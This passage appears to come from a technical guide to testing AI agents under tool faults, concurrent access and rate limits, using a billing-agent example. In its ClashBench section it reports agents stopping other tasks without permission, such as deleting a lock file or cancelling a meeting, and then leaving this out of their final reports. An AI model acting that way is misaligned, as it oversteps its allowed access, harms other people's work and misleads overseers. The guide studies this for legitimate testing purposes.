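*MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) collects 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used MCP servers. Of these, 949 include advice on what to do next, and half of that advice suits only some callers, such as a person who can open a terminal. Xu and Wu then tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, in 168 prepared situations where a tool call failed, varying the error message but keeping the failure the same. The table shows how often the models recovered from two of the seven types of failure.

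| Message | Expired login | Rate limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Operation failed." | 61% | 59% |
| The cause alone | 82% | 5% |
| The cause, plus advice to run a terminal command (login) or "Wait before retrying." (rate limit) | 45% | 6% |
| The cause, plus the name of the tool to call | 84% | 88% |

The agents had no terminal, but they had a tool for logging in. One sentence about a terminal command still made many of them give up, and GPT-6 Astra's recovery rate fell from 75% to 6%. Wording hardly mattered when the mistake was in the agent's own call, such as a missing argument, because the agent could see what to correct.

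The rate-limit column needs a caveat because the simulated service accepted an immediate retry, so agents that ignored the limit scored better than agents that respected it. That probably explains why the uninformative message "Operation failed." did so much better than a message stating the true cause. A tester should decide how the agent ought to respond before choosing the message, and the simulated service should enforce any wait that the message mentions.

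Where the error message appears also affects whether a model recovers. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested this on 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. When they left a temporary error in the tool's result, where it normally appears, five of the six models in their main experiment repeated the call at most 37% of the time. When they removed the failed call from the history and restated the error in a user message, the same five models almost always did the right thing.

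However, removing the failed call made Llama-3.3-70B much less likely to stop after errors it couldn't fix. It normally stopped after 95% of these errors, but only 2% when a note replaced the failed call. When the researchers kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message after it, the model stopped every time.

Woo and colleagues then built the last of these forms into an inference engine, the software that runs the model. It raised the pass rate on ToolMaze's explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion, but made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks. The researchers set their plans before collecting data but publicly registered only one part, which covered seven smaller models. They also warn that advice to retry can lead to a duplicate payment.

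The instructions at the start of a run can also change the result. One version of ToolMaze's prompt includes a warning about tool failures and suggestions for handling them. On quiet transient faults, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview completed 7% of tasks without the warning and 43% with it. In Kraishan's experiment, a one-line instruction to check each result didn't improve detection, so the gain may depend on how much the prompt explains.

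For the billing agent, this means using the prompt the company will use in production and copying error messages from the real payment service.

### Whether the agent has another route

An outage at the company's payment processor tests whether the agent switches to a second processor if there is one, or stops and reports the problem if there isn't. The tester has to know which of these behaviors a task measures before grading it.

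ToolMaze makes this explicit by listing every valid route through each task. Tasks have one route at the first level, two at the second and third, and six on average at the fourth. Agents recovered best at the second level, where a route around the broken tool was easy to find. They did worse at the first level, which had no alternative route, and at the third and fourth, where the alternatives involved longer chains of tools.

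When several tools can do the same job, a fault placed on one of them has no effect if the agent calls a different one. ToolMaze solves this by attaching the fault to the group of interchangeable tools. The first one the agent calls fails, and the others keep working.

For a quiet fault, the other route may be a source of correct information. *SSCBench* points out that this information can also come too late, after the wrong value has influenced the agent's actions. If the ledger shows Birch's correct balance only after the charge, the agent can report the mistake or refund the charge, but it can no longer avoid the mistake.

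### How the injector works

An injector sits between the harness and the tools. It looks like a tool server to the agent and a client to the real server, so testers don't have to modify either. Iannillo and colleagues divide its work into four stages: observing the call, deciding whether to disturb it, acting, and recording what happened.

The pseudocode below disturbs the n-th attempt to charge Birch.

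```
n = 1                  # which matching call to disturb
length = 1             # how many matching calls the fault lasts
stage = "before"       # fail before or after the tool acts
fault_reply = error("payment service unavailable")
count = 0

for each tool call:
    # observe
    match = (call.tool == "charge" and call.customer == "Birch")
    if match: count = count + 1

    # decide
    fire = match and (n <= count < n + length)

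    # act
    real_reply = none
    if not (fire and stage == "before"):
        real_reply = run the real tool
    if fire: reply = fault_reply
    else:    reply = real_reply

    # record
    log(call, count, fire, stage, real_reply, reply)
    send reply to the harness
```

With these settings, Alder's charge passes through unchanged. Birch's first charge matches, so the agent gets an error and the request never reaches the payment service. If the agent tries again, the count reaches 2, the fault ends, and Birch pays $80 once. Setting the length to infinity makes the fault permanent. Setting the stage to "after" lets the charge go through but still returns an error, so a blind retry could charge Birch twice. To inject a wrong value, the tester sets the stage to "after" and replaces the error with an altered copy of the real reply.

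The matching rule should specify the customer. A rule that matched "the second charge" would inject the fault into Birch's charge in one run and Cedar's in another if the agent changed the order.

Retries in the harness can hide a fault from the model. Woo and colleagues note that LangChain, a widely used harness, offers an add-on that retries failed tools automatically. If the add-on retries three times, a fault that lasts one call tests the add-on, and the error never reaches the model. A test of the model's own response needs a fault that persists through all the harness's retries.

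*ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) stores fault-injection rules with each of its 6,800 tasks, which run on simulated databases, search tools, files and calendars. A rule can select calls by tool, position, argument pattern or random draw. Each task also limits the number of steps, calls and retries, so an agent can't keep trying until it succeeds.

When the injector places faults at random, two agents run with the same seed can still get different faults. If the injector draws one random number per call, an agent that makes an extra ledger query shifts all its later draws by one call, so its faults land in different places from the other agent's. The tester can avoid this by computing each draw from the seed, the tool, the customer and the attempt number. Birch's first charge then gets the same draw in every run with that seed, whatever the agent did before.

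The random seed used to choose faults should not depend on which agent is being tested. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* lists the method under test among the inputs to its seeds. If the seeds are computed exactly as described, two methods would get different faults even in trials meant to match.

### The MCP-Injector experiment

Iannillo and colleagues used their injector in the experiment that produced the 60% fall in task scores. They ran each combination of task, model and harness with three seeds under three conditions, for 1,350 runs in total. In the first condition the agent called its tools directly, in the second the injector passed every call through unchanged, and in the third the injector added faults from the mined mix. The second condition was there to check that the injector does no harm by itself. The injector added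 an estimated 0.1 to 0.5 seconds per call, and none of the 18 score comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests.

When faults were injected, 56% of runs produced a lower-quality answer, the most common outcome. The researchers read the reasoning of the larger model in one harness and found no case where it correctly determined whether a fault was permanent. It tended either to attribute the fault to the parameters it had chosen and retry with small changes, or to switch to a similar tool.

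The 120-billion-parameter model tolerated faults no better than the 20-billion-parameter one. It kept no larger a share of its fault-free score (p = 0.96), and it finished 91.1% of its runs under faults, compared with 95.6% for the smaller model. These results are uncertain enough that either model could have a modest advantage. The larger model also faced more faults per run (4.6 against 3.9), and both worked within a short context window of 16,000 tokens. In ToolMaze, which compares six open models, a tenfold increase in size went with 17.9 points more success on clean tasks but only 4.9 points more recovery from faults. Size seems to help with faults, but much less than with the task itself.

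The table splits the runs in the fault condition into those that encountered a fault and those that didn't. It compares each group's average task-completion score, out of 10, with the average for the same tasks and seeds in the pass-through condition.

| Runs in the fault condition | Number | Score without faults | Score in the fault condition | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one fault fired | 395 | 8.15 | 2.72 | 67% |
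| No fault fired | 55 | 7.61 | 6.93 | 9% |
| All | 450 | 8.08 | 3.23 | 60% |

Both percentages are correct. The 60% measures what happened when the researchers switched the fault mix on, and the 67% measures what happened when a fault actually reached the agent.

Excluding runs can itself bias the results. In 26 of the 55 runs, the injector had drawn an intermittent fault that never fired, mostly by chance. In the other 29, the agent made no tool calls. One of these agents did a set of unit conversions from memory and scored 9.3 for completing the task. Dropping the runs without tool calls removes the agents that avoid their tools, so testers should report the result with and without the excluded runs and count the two groups separately.

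Kraishan had the same problem on a larger scale. Timeouts and corrupted values could affect any tool, and they fired in 97% to 99% of runs. A missing tool or a renamed parameter could fire only when the agent called one particular tool, so these faults fired in only 71% and 74% of runs, respectively. Kraishan excluded the runs in which no fault fired, leaving 1,694 of 1,920.

The mix of faults that fire can also differ from the planned mix. In MCP-Injector, permanent wrong outputs made up 12.5% of the planned mix but 28.9% of the faults that fired. Agents kept calling tools that seemed to work, so runs with these faults averaged 7.5 faults each, compared with 4.2 for runs with permanent explicit errors. Counting faults per run as well as in total shows this difference.

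### Checking the injector with scripted agents

An injector can itself have bugs, as MCP-Injector's intermittent faults show. Before collecting any data, Kraishan ran an automatic check on every task. It confirmed that clean runs contained no faults, that each fault fired exactly once and not too early, and that a corrupted value kept its type and did not change the underlying data. It also confirmed that the same inputs produced the same faults.

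Such checks show that a fault fires, but not that it tests anything. To check that it does, testers can write two short programs for each fault and run them in place of the agent. One follows the task's reference solution and must pass, while the other makes the mistake that the fault should expose and must fail.

| Fault | Script that must pass | Script that must fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The payment service refuses Birch's charge once | Sends the charge again | Skips Birch and marks all three invoices paid |
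| The payment key has expired | Stops and reports the expired key | Marks the invoices paid without charging anyone |
| The ledger answers after 30 seconds | Waits up to a minute | Gives up after ten seconds |
| The invoice list omits Cedar | Compares the list with the invoice count and fetches the rest | Charges two customers and emails "$200" |
| The ledger shows $320 instead of $400 | Compares the total with the three charges and emails "$400" | Emails "$320" |

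Both scripts should also pass a clean run. Otherwise, the second might fail for a reason unrelated to the fault. Neither script contains a language model, so they cost almost nothing to run and behave the same way every time.

If the must-pass script fails, the task may be impossible, the fault may last longer than intended, or the grader may be wrong. In the fourth row, for example, that script can pass only if some tool reports the number of unpaid invoices. If the must-fail script passes, the fault either never fired or didn't affect the outcome.

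ToolMisuseBench shows why both scripts are useful. Sigdel and Baral tested three rule-based programs on 1,000 tasks, and each completed 25%. The programs completed about half the tasks with timeouts and half of those with changed tool interfaces, but none of those with rate limits or refused authorisation. Allowing the programs 32 calls instead of 4 didn't help. Sigdel and Baral conclude that the programs' planning was the main weakness. That may be right, but the programs would also have scored zero if the tasks were impossible. A script that knew the correct response would show whether they were.

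The timeout tasks may have the opposite problem. The simplest program had a recovery rate of zero on them but still completed 49.9%, while the programs that could repair their calls completed 50.2%. The timeout apparently didn't block the tasks that the simplest program finished. The tester could identify those tasks by running a script that gives up after any timeout, and then move the fault to a call that the task depends on.

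## Designing tasks in which agents act at the same time

When two agents work on the same data, a run can go wrong even if every tool works as specified and each agent does its job correctly. Programmers call this a race because the result depends on which calls arrive first. Races can also happen when a single agent sends several calls at once or when two processes resume the same paused run, but two agents are the simplest case.

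### Why tests run one after another miss races

Suppose a company mistakenly starts two billing agents on the same three invoices. If the first agent finishes before the second starts, the second finds no unpaid invoices and charges nobody. A tester could run the agents in this order a thousand times without seeing a double charge, because no invoice changes after an agent reads it but before that agent acts on it. If the agents overlap, both can read that a customer, Birch, owes $80 before either sends a charge, and Birch then pays $160.

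Most agent benchmarks run one task at a time. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) notes this about SWE-bench and instead tests whether code changes that agents wrote in parallel still work when combined. Two changes can merge without a conflicting line and still fail the tests. Races are possible in many ordinary tasks. *Mind the Gap* (2025) examined 66 tasks in banking, travel and office work and found 56 in which an agent reads something and later acts as if what it read hadn't changed. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) reproduced a race that silently lost data in a real product, ByteDance's agent application deer-flow.

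Agents are more exposed to races than conventional programs because they reason between reading and writing, and the data can change in the meantime. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that systems of several agents should make controlling simultaneous access a priority. It points out that a simple tool call takes milliseconds, while a model may reason for seconds or minutes. It adds that an overall success rate hides the resulting failures. A system that succeeds 70% of the time might fail 20% of the time because of outdated information alone.

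### Lost updates, stale reads and occupied resources

In a lost update, two agents read the same record, each writes back its own version, and the later write erases the earlier one. Suppose agent 1 has to take 10% off Birch's $80 invoice, and agent 2 has to add a $20 delivery fee. Both read $80. Agent 1 writes $72, then agent 2 writes $100, which erases the discount. If the tool accepted "add $20" instead of a new total, both changes could survive, so the tool may be what needs fixing.

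In a stale read, an agent acts on information that another agent has since changed. Agent 1 reads that Birch owes $80. While it prepares the charge, agent 2 charges Birch and marks the invoice paid. Agent 1 then charges Birch again.

A conflict over an occupied resource arises when an agent needs something that another task is using and the two can't share it. Suppose the ledger accepts one batch update at a time, and agent 1 has locked it to mark its invoices paid. Agent 2 can wait, stop and report the problem, or remove the lock. If it removes the lock, agent 1's batch may fail, and the ledger would then show that customers who have paid still owe money.

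The locked ledger returns an explicit error. Lost updates and stale reads usually don't, so both agents report success.

### Forcing the collision

Suppose two agents start at random times within the same 60 seconds, and each is vulnerable for the 2 seconds between reading Birch's invoice and charging Birch. They collide if they start less than 2 seconds apart. The probability of this is 1 − (58/60)², or about 6.6%. For a vulnerable period of w seconds and starts spread over T seconds, the probability is 1 − (1 − w/T)².

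| Time between read and write | Runs that collide | Average runs needed for 20 collisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 milliseconds, as in a conventional program | 0.0067% | 300,000 |
| 2 seconds | 6.6% | 305 |
| 20 seconds | 56% | 36 |
| Any length, with a barrier | 100% | 20 |

A barrier is a point where the test holds each agent until both have arrived. The injector can provide one because every tool call already passes through it:

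1. It lets both agents read Birch's invoice.
2. When an agent sends its charge, it holds the call.
3. Once both charges are waiting, it releases them one at a time, in an order that the tester has chosen.

The position of the barrier determines what the test measures. An agent can't reconsider a charge once it has sent it, so holding the charges tests the payment service and the harness. The injector can instead test the agents' caution by holding the replies to their reads until both have requested the invoice. Both agents then start with the same information, but each can still check the invoice again before charging.

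A barrier needs a time limit, or agent 1 will wait forever if agent 2 never sends a charge. The limit should be shorter than the harness's timeout, so that the test doesn't also inject a timeout. A missed collision may be a good sign, since agent 2 can't read the invoice if the system locks it while agent 1 works on it. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) let a blocked writer wait 250 milliseconds and then record that the race missed its window.

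A script can also stand in for the second agent. *EnvOS* (2026) makes a non-malicious change to the environment after an agent checks a value but before it acts on it. Using a script is cheaper than running two models and easier to repeat, but it shows only how one agent responds.

A barrier tests only an order that somebody has thought of, but two agents making seven calls each can interleave them in 3,432 ways. Most of these are equivalent, because the order of two calls matters only if they touch the same data and at least one of them changes it. Testers of conventional software have the same problem on a larger scale. *REINS* (2026) describes how they control the scheduling and either work through the possible orders systematically or sample them at random, because repeating a program many times rarely triggers the unusual ones. Testers of agents can use barriers for pairs of calls that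 look dangerous and random orders to search for other pairs that cause problems.

### What forcing costs in realism

A barrier shows what happens when agents collide, but not how often they would collide in service. Zheng and colleagues measured both on a PostgreSQL database, using 16 operations such as deleting a file or granting access. One method they tested checks the record again just before writing. When a competing change landed between the check and the write, 45.5% of trials ended in an unsafe write, the same rate as with no check. These were all the trials in which the change made the action unsafe. When competing changes arrived at random times, the method produced unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, because the check leaves only a fraction of a millisecond in which a change can go undetected.

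A tester can estimate the risk in production by multiplying the failure rate in barrier runs by the collision rate in ordinary runs. If a pair of agents double-charges in half of the barrier runs and would collide in 6.6% of ordinary runs, about 3.3% of ordinary runs will end in a double charge. The collision rate should come from production logs because it depends heavily on the workload. Khan measured stale-read rates of 1%, 35% and 100% in three workloads, but designed two of them to produce the extremes.

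If a test contains only harmful collisions, a system can pass it by refusing to write whenever anything has changed. Zheng and colleagues therefore paired each harmful change with a harmless one. In the billing example, agent 2 might mark Birch's invoice paid in one run and correct Birch's phone number in another. A guard that compared version numbers, which rise with every edit to a record, stopped all the unsafe writes in the main test but also blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe. A guard that checked the relevant condition, such as whether the invoice was still unpaid, blocked none of the safe actions, but it let through all five extra hazards that depended on conditions nobody had written into it.

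### Deciding whether a run passed

A run passes if its final state matches some order in which the agents could have run one after the other, and if no invariant breaks. Database researchers call the first condition serializability. It allows for cases where different orders give different correct results, as with Birch's discount and delivery fee:

| What happened | Final invoice | Exact match to $92 | Match to some order |
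| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discount, then fee | $92 | Pass | Pass |
| Fee, then discount | $90 | Fail | Pass |
| Both read $80, fee written last | $100 | Fail | Fail |
| Both read $80, discount written last | $72 | Fail | Fail |

If the barrier releases the agents in each order equally often, exact matching would reject about half of the correct runs. Exact matching works only when every order leads to the same state, such as when both agents try to collect the same three invoices. To find the acceptable states, a tester can run the scripted reference solutions in every order. Two agents have 2 orders, three have 6 and five have 120, so small groups are more practical.

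The final state should include the emails as well as the ledger. Suppose agent 2 reads the ledger while agent 1 is halfway through, then emails finance that the company has collected $120. The ledger may end up correct, but no serial order would have produced that email.

The invariants need a separate check because agents can take a forbidden step and still reach a correct final state. If Birch pays twice and gets one refund, the final balances match those from a serial order, but the double payment still broke an invariant. The tester can catch this with an effect ledger, a record of every side effect, hidden from the agents.

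Each agent must also be able to finish its task whichever agent goes first. If agent 1 has to close Birch's account and agent 2 has to charge Birch, agent 2 can't finish if agent 1 goes first, however well the system handles races. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes such a failure to a badly specified task.

Lyu and colleagues also give an example of why the rule has to cover the whole outcome. One agent was repairing services that ran a faulty software image while another created a trial copy of one of those services. The second agent read the faulty image at 4.5 seconds and made the copy at 6.1 seconds. The first agent made its repair at 8.2 seconds but missed the copy, because it had listed the services before the copy existed. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy still ran the faulty image, which could not have happened if the agents had run one after the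 other, in either order. The agents never wrote to the same object, so giving each agent its own files or records would not have prevented this.

### What it costs to coordinate agents

Lyu and colleagues used the serial-order rule to compare several ways of preventing races. They took five tasks each from WorkBench, a simulated office, and AIOpsLab, a test of repairing live services. Those tasks never race by themselves, so for each one they wrote a colliding task for a second agent. They ran each of the ten pairs ten times per method, using DeepSeek V4 Flash.

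Locking reserves whatever an agent reads or writes until the agent finishes. Optimistic control lets agents work freely, but when it detects a conflict, it makes one of them start again. CoAgent, the researchers' own method, ranks the agents at the start. When a higher-ranked agent changes something that a lower-ranked one has read, CoAgent notifies the lower-ranked agent, which repairs only the affected part of its work. CoAgent also undoes and reapplies writes that arrived in the wrong order.

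| Method | Speed compared with running one at a time | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No coordination | About 1.5× | Only 13% of runs correct |
| Locking | 1.04× | 0.81 deadlocks per run, where each agent waits for the other |
| Optimistic control | 0.93× | 0.95 restarts per run |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | An agent misjudged a notice in 5 of 100 runs |

Locking and optimistic control prevented most of the wrong results but lost nearly all the time that parallel work saves. Optimistic control also used 1.83 times as many tokens as running the agents one at a time, compared with 1.15 times for CoAgent. This happens because agents read widely and take a long time to reason, so their locks block a lot of other work and their restarts discard a lot of completed work.

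The 13% applies only to one inexpensive model, on pairs that the researchers built to collide. CoAgent would also lose some of its speed on billing tasks, because payments and emails can't be undone, and CoAgent makes an agent wait to send them until every higher-ranked agent has finished.

### Races that do no damage

A race doesn't always spoil the result. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) presents software that guards text shared by several agents. It defines a structural race as two agents reading the same version of a text and both submitting changes based on it, without either rereading the text after the first change goes in. A program can find such races in a log without judging the content.

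In one experiment, four agents designed a data pipeline, each writing one part and reading the others. Without the guard, 590 of 639 accepted changes relied on an outdated version of another part, compared with none of 638 with the guard. Khan did not measure whether the outdated information made the designs worse.

Two other experiments measured the quality of the result. When each agent wrote its own text, all 600 runs (300 with the guard and 300 without) gave coherent results, possibly because the tasks were too easy to reveal a difference. When four agents wrote to a single text, the result contradicted itself in all 90 runs with the guard and in 77 of 90 (85.6%) without it. The guard made agents retry until more of their changes were accepted, so more incompatible changes ended up in the text. A language model judged coherence, and Khan had not checked its judgments against human ones.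 Even so, a tester should count races and damaged results separately, because preventing a race may not improve the result.

A log can also omit what an agent relied on. In another of Khan's experiments, 74% of the agents' references to shared texts were to texts they hadn't fetched in that step. The tester should keep a record of reads for the whole run, because the billing agent may act at call 4 on a balance it read at call 1.

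### Taking a resource from another task

*CLASHBENCH* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when a resource they need is already in use. In each of its 268 cases, an existing task holds a resource, such as a file lock, disk space or a meeting room, and the agent is then given another task that needs it. The agent has enough access to stop the existing task but has not been told that it may.

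To check that each conflict was real, the researchers required the requested task to succeed when the resource was free, run into difficulty while a healthy existing task held it, and succeed again after its release. Separate programs then graded the two tasks, so an agent couldn't get a clean result just by finishing its own task.

In 44.5% of runs across 17 models and 30 combinations of model and harness, the agent completed the requested task but the existing task failed. The rate ranged from 25.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61.2% for Qwen3.8-Max, both in the Claude Code harness. In one run, an agent cancelled a team's recurring meeting to free the only suitable room for a client meeting. It then reported that it had booked the client meeting but didn't mention the cancellation.

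A language model that read the full records found deliberate interference in 57.1% of runs. Among runs where the agent explicitly recognised the conflict, that share was 68.5%. Even when instructed to avoid affecting existing work, agents succeeded at the other task's expense in 38.2% of runs. In 31.9% of the successful takeovers that the researchers audited, the agent's final message mentioned neither the conflict nor the interference.

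Xie and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often takeovers happen in practice. Most cases ran only once per setting, so small differences between models are uncertain, but takeovers occurred in at least a quarter of the runs in every setting.

### Whether the model or the system should prevent conflicts

Yang and colleagues propose testing three abilities separately. For the billing agent, the tests might look like this:

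- **Anticipating a conflict:** The prompt mentions that another agent is collecting unpaid invoices. A good agent arranges who will charge whom before it starts.
- **Detecting a conflict:** The prompt doesn't mention the other agent, but the ledger rejects a write because the invoice has changed. A good agent recognises that its information is out of date.
- **Resolving a conflict:** The agent learns that agent 1 has locked the ledger. A good agent waits, negotiates or asks someone to decide.

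The ClashBench results suggest that resolution is a serious weakness, since many agents recognised the conflict and interfered anyway. What agents are told about the conflict also affects how they respond. Zheng and colleagues blocked unsafe writes by four small models and recorded how often the models tried again when no retry was safe. The models retried 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the record. The rate was 26.6% when they were given the current record instead, and 1.6% when they were told the exact condition that had failed and its current value.

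Yang and colleagues argue against relying on capable models to settle conflicts among themselves, because collisions become almost certain as the number of agents grows, however good the model is, and because nobody can audit coordination that exists only in a model's weights. They don't think ordinary database methods are enough either, because locks and restarts are so wasteful when an agent reasons for minutes. They want models and systems to be designed together.

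The evidence favours having the system prevent lost updates and stale reads. A better model can make a collision less likely by checking the invoice again before charging, but another agent can still act between the check and the charge. The protection also shouldn't depend on the model copying information correctly. When Zheng and colleagues let models supply the version number that a guard compared, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes because some models wrote the wrong number. No decisions led to unsafe writes when the surrounding software recorded the number itself.

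The outcome of a conflict over an occupied resource depends more on the model's behavior, because an agent with enough access can remove the resource's protection. In one ClashBench run, an agent deleted a lock file that another process was using and carried on. The company can limit this by denying the billing agent permission to remove other tasks' locks, but the agent still has to decide what to do when the ledger is busy. The suite should test that decision with production permissions and check both agent 1's and agent 2's invoices.

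## Designing rapid-fire tasks

An agent can overwhelm a tool with correct calls if it makes them too fast. A rapid-fire task keeps each call easy but increases the number of calls, their rate, or the speed at which new instructions arrive.

### Three kinds of load

| Load | Billing example | What it reveals | What it mainly tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burst of parallel calls | The agent sends 40 charges at once | Whether refused charges get another try or disappear | The harness, and the model if it sees the refusals |
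| Sustained high rate | Three new invoices arrive every second for ten minutes | Whether a backlog builds up, and how long it takes to clear | The service and the harness |
| Overlapping instructions | Finance writes "leave Cedar out" while the agent is charging Birch | Whether the agent changes its plan in time | The model, once the harness delivers the message |

Testers have to create bursts on purpose because they can't rely on ordinary traffic to produce them. In the production traffic analyzed in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026), only 0.225% of pairs of model requests that branched from the same earlier request overlapped in time. Tool calls may overlap more often than model requests.

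A model can request 40 charges in one reply without causing a burst. The test bench in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) labels such a batch "parallel tool calls", but the label doesn't guarantee that the calls run at the same time. The simulated payment service should therefore log when each charge arrives. If the charges arrive half a second apart, the harness has sent them one after another, and the test may never reach the service's limit.

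### How a rate limit works

Many services use a token bucket to limit how often callers can make requests. Suppose the payment service's bucket holds up to 10 tokens and gains 2 per second. Each accepted charge uses one token. When the bucket is empty, the service refuses new charges, usually with HTTP status code 429, "Too Many Requests".

If the agent sends 40 charges at once, the service accepts 10 and refuses 30. The bucket gains 2 tokens per second, so clearing those 30 takes at least 15 seconds. In general, n simultaneous calls take at least (n − C)/r seconds, where C is the bucket's capacity and r is its refill rate.

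A sustained rate can take longer to cause problems. At a steady 3 charges per second, the bucket loses a net one token per second and is empty after 10 seconds. At 2.1 per second it lasts 100 seconds, so the problem wouldn't appear in a one-minute test. If 3 charges per second keep coming for ten minutes and the harness queues the ones the service can't accept, 590 charges are still waiting at the end and take almost five more minutes to clear.

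### What retries do to the load

The 30 refused charges have to be sent again, and the timing matters. The table shows the same burst under five retry rules, assuming that calls take no time and refused calls use no tokens.

| When refused charges try again | Calls sent in total | Last charge accepted after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every tenth of a second | 2,365 | 15 seconds |
| Every second | 280 | 15 seconds |
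| After 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, all in step | 144 | 31 seconds |
| After 5 seconds, as the service instructs | 100 | 15 seconds |
| Each at its own time, assigned by the service | 70 | 15 seconds |

Fast retries add thousands of calls but save no time. On a real service they can even lose time, because the service also has to do work to refuse a call. If the harness instead gives up after three attempts one second apart, only 14 of the 40 charges go through.

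The third row is exponential backoff, where the wait doubles after every refusal. It makes half as many calls as retrying every second but takes twice as long. All the waiting charges retry at the same moments, and between those moments the bucket fills and can't store more tokens. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, recommends adding a random delay, called jitter, to spread out the retries. With up to one random second added to each wait, the charges that retry together after 15 seconds would arrive over as much as four seconds, while the bucket gained up to eight more tokens.

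A service can also send a "retry-after" value with each refusal. Five seconds works well here because an empty bucket takes that long to fill. If the value were 15 seconds, the bucket would sit full for ten of them, and the last charge would go through after 45 seconds.

Retries multiply when several layers of software make them. Suppose the harness tries each charge three times, the tool server tries each of those three times, and the server's payment library does the same. One charge can then reach the payment service 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times. Three is a realistic number, since it is the default in AWS's *Configure retry behavior in the Amazon SDK for Java 2.x*. The 30 refused charges could become 810 calls, and a model that decides to try again adds a fourth layer. With five layers, as the Amazon Builders' Library calculates, the load grows 243-fold. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry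 calls* advises developers to retry at only one layer. (Retries can also repeat a charge that went through, which needs tests of its own.)

To find out which layer is retrying, the tester can follow *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), whose test bench separately records when the network software resends a message, a caller continues an existing call, the agent repeats the action, or somebody checks what happened. The ratio of calls received by the payment service to calls requested by the model then shows how much the layers in between add to the call count.

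Harness retries can hide rate limits and other short faults from the model. The harness in *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) retries up to eight times with growing, randomised delays, but a long run of refusals can outlast all eight. In the negotiation experiments in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), ten retries were enough for all three main models, but sustained limits on access to a fourth model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, used up the retries 20 times.

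### Agents that share a quota

Several agents often share one quota. In *Astra vs. The Boys*, Arnaldi describes how a developer's agents opened 206 pull requests (proposed code changes) in three days while looking for bugs in Effect, a programming library. Each pull request needed automatic tests, which exhausted the project's quota on GitHub's test machines on the second day. The queue started moving again only after another company donated more machines, about 30 minutes after the maintainers asked for help.

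A short test can easily miss the slow exhaustion of a request quota. *Rate Limiting Research Summary* (orneryd, 2025) reports an incident in which 25 parallel agent tasks made just over 5,100 requests in an hour, against a limit of 5,000. At a steady pace, the tasks would have taken about 59 minutes to use up the quota.

*HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3 of 11 coding agents failed while sharing one account with a model provider. It estimates that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures. The team then built a proxy that sits between agents and the provider, limits simultaneous requests and retries failed ones. When the provider sends a retry-after value, the proxy uses it instead of its own computed delay.

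To test the proxy, they raised the number of simulated agents in steps, with a limit of 50 requests per minute. Without the proxy, all 5 agents finished at the first step, but none finished in the runs with 10, 20 or 50. With the proxy, at most 10% failed at any step. The sharp drop in completions between 5 and 10 agents is partly a result of the test design, because a simulated agent quit at its first error instead of retrying. Elapsed time would have been a misleading measure, because the agents without the proxy stopped sooner by failing.

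Another scenario had 11 agents and random connection errors. The full proxy lost no agents, the proxy without retries lost 7, and a cap on simultaneous requests alone lost 9. The full proxy lost 2 agents in a separate run of the same scenario, so small differences mean little, but retries clearly mattered. The researchers argue that retries by individual agents would collide and trigger the limit again, which fits the bucket arithmetic above, but they didn't test this.

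### PeakBench: planning and scheduling parallel calls

An agent that sends calls in parallel has to know which ones can run at the same time and how many the system can handle. *PeakBench* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests these abilities separately on 300 workflows of 2 to 15 tool calls.

In the planning test, models must identify which calls have to wait for others. In the billing task, the three charges can run at the same time, but the batch update has to wait for all of them. The researchers found the correct answers by running each workflow in a sandbox and changing the order of its calls to see what broke. They score models by F1, which is 1 if a model finds every real dependency and lists no false ones.

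The scheduling test gives the model the correct dependencies and asks it to choose a start time for each call. A simulator replays the schedule on machines of three sizes, using measured demands such as processor time and memory. It then computes the capacity violation area:

CVA = Σₖ Δₖ Σₘ max(uₖₘ − 1, 0)

Here Δₖ is the length of period k in seconds, and uₖₘ is the load on resource m divided by its capacity. If calls need 12 GB of memory for two seconds on a machine with 8 GB, they exceed its capacity by half, which adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the total.

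The table gives the results, averaged over the three machines. "Costs shown" means the model received each call's duration and resource needs, along with the machine's capacity.

| Scheduler | Dependencies found (F1) | Overload, costs hidden | Overload, costs shown | Seconds, costs hidden | Seconds, costs shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.84 | 3.70 | 3.16 | 13.3 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.81 | 4.03 | 2.94 | 12.6 | 9.1 |
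| GLM-5 | 0.77 | 4.62 | 3.16 | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| o3 | 0.77 | 4.31 | 3.25 | 13.0 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.76 | 4.36 | 3.27 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.73 | 3.46 | 3.49 | 12.6 | 9.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.69 | 4.43 | 4.13 | 11.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.66 | 4.59 | 4.17 | 13.1 | 8.8 |
| Every call as early as possible | – | 5.87 | – | 8.6 | – |
| One call at a time | – | 2.93 | – | 15.2 | – |
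| Best simple rule | – | – | 2.93 | – | 9.1 |

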